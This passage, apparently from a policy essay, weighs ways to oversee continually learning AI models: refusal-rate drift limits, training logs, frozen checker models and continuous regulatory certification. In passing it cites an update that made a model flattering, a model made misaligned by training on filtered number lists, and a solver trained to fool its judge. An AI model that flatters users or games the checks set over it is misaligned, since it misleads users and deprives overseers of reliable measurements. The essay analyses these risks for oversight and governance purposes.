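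Measurement error makes a drift limit hard to set. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the developer tests every update on 500 new ones. If the limit is a fall of one percentage point, about one test in eight will exceed it by chance, even if the model never changes. At 1,752 updates a year, that means over 200 false alarms. A three-point limit would leave only a few, but real falls of two points would often go undetected. Using 5,000 requests would make the one-point limit workable, but would require ten times as much testing. The limit would also cover only behaviour that the developer measures. It would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

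Logs are the easiest of the four to introduce, but they are more useful for investigating accidents than for preventing them. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each cycle, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50,000 hours to read one billion. Software can search the logs for known problems, but some data can teach a model harmful behavior without showing any visible sign of it. In one case, a model became misaligned after training on filtered lists of numbers. The logs would also contain customers' private work, so developers would have to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

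Separating a model into stable and changeable parts would offer stronger protection if anyone could do it. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan asks whether methods such as elastic weight consolidation could protect a core of unchanging beliefs. Chan also cites evidence that a skill depends on a broad foundation of other skills, which makes it difficult to isolate. For now, developers can get some of the benefit by using a separate, frozen model to check the learning model's actions. They should keep the checker's verdicts out of the reward, or the learning model may be trained to fool the checker, as Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to fool its judge.

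Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring of how a model behaves. Its value to regulators would depend on the measurements, which can miss problems. A regulator watching OpenAI's figures in April 2025 would have seen good test results and satisfied users. Regulators would therefore need their own tests, kept secret so that no developer could train on them, and enough staff to investigate odd results.

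A more modest version would build on the FDA's plans. A regulator could approve a developer's procedure for updates, with the approval expiring on a set date or earlier if the model crossed a drift limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative already recommends specifying how long evaluations remain valid. For small components such as content filters, a certified region could be part of the evidence. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would have to rely on repeated tests and choose an expiry date without much data on how quickly such models drift.
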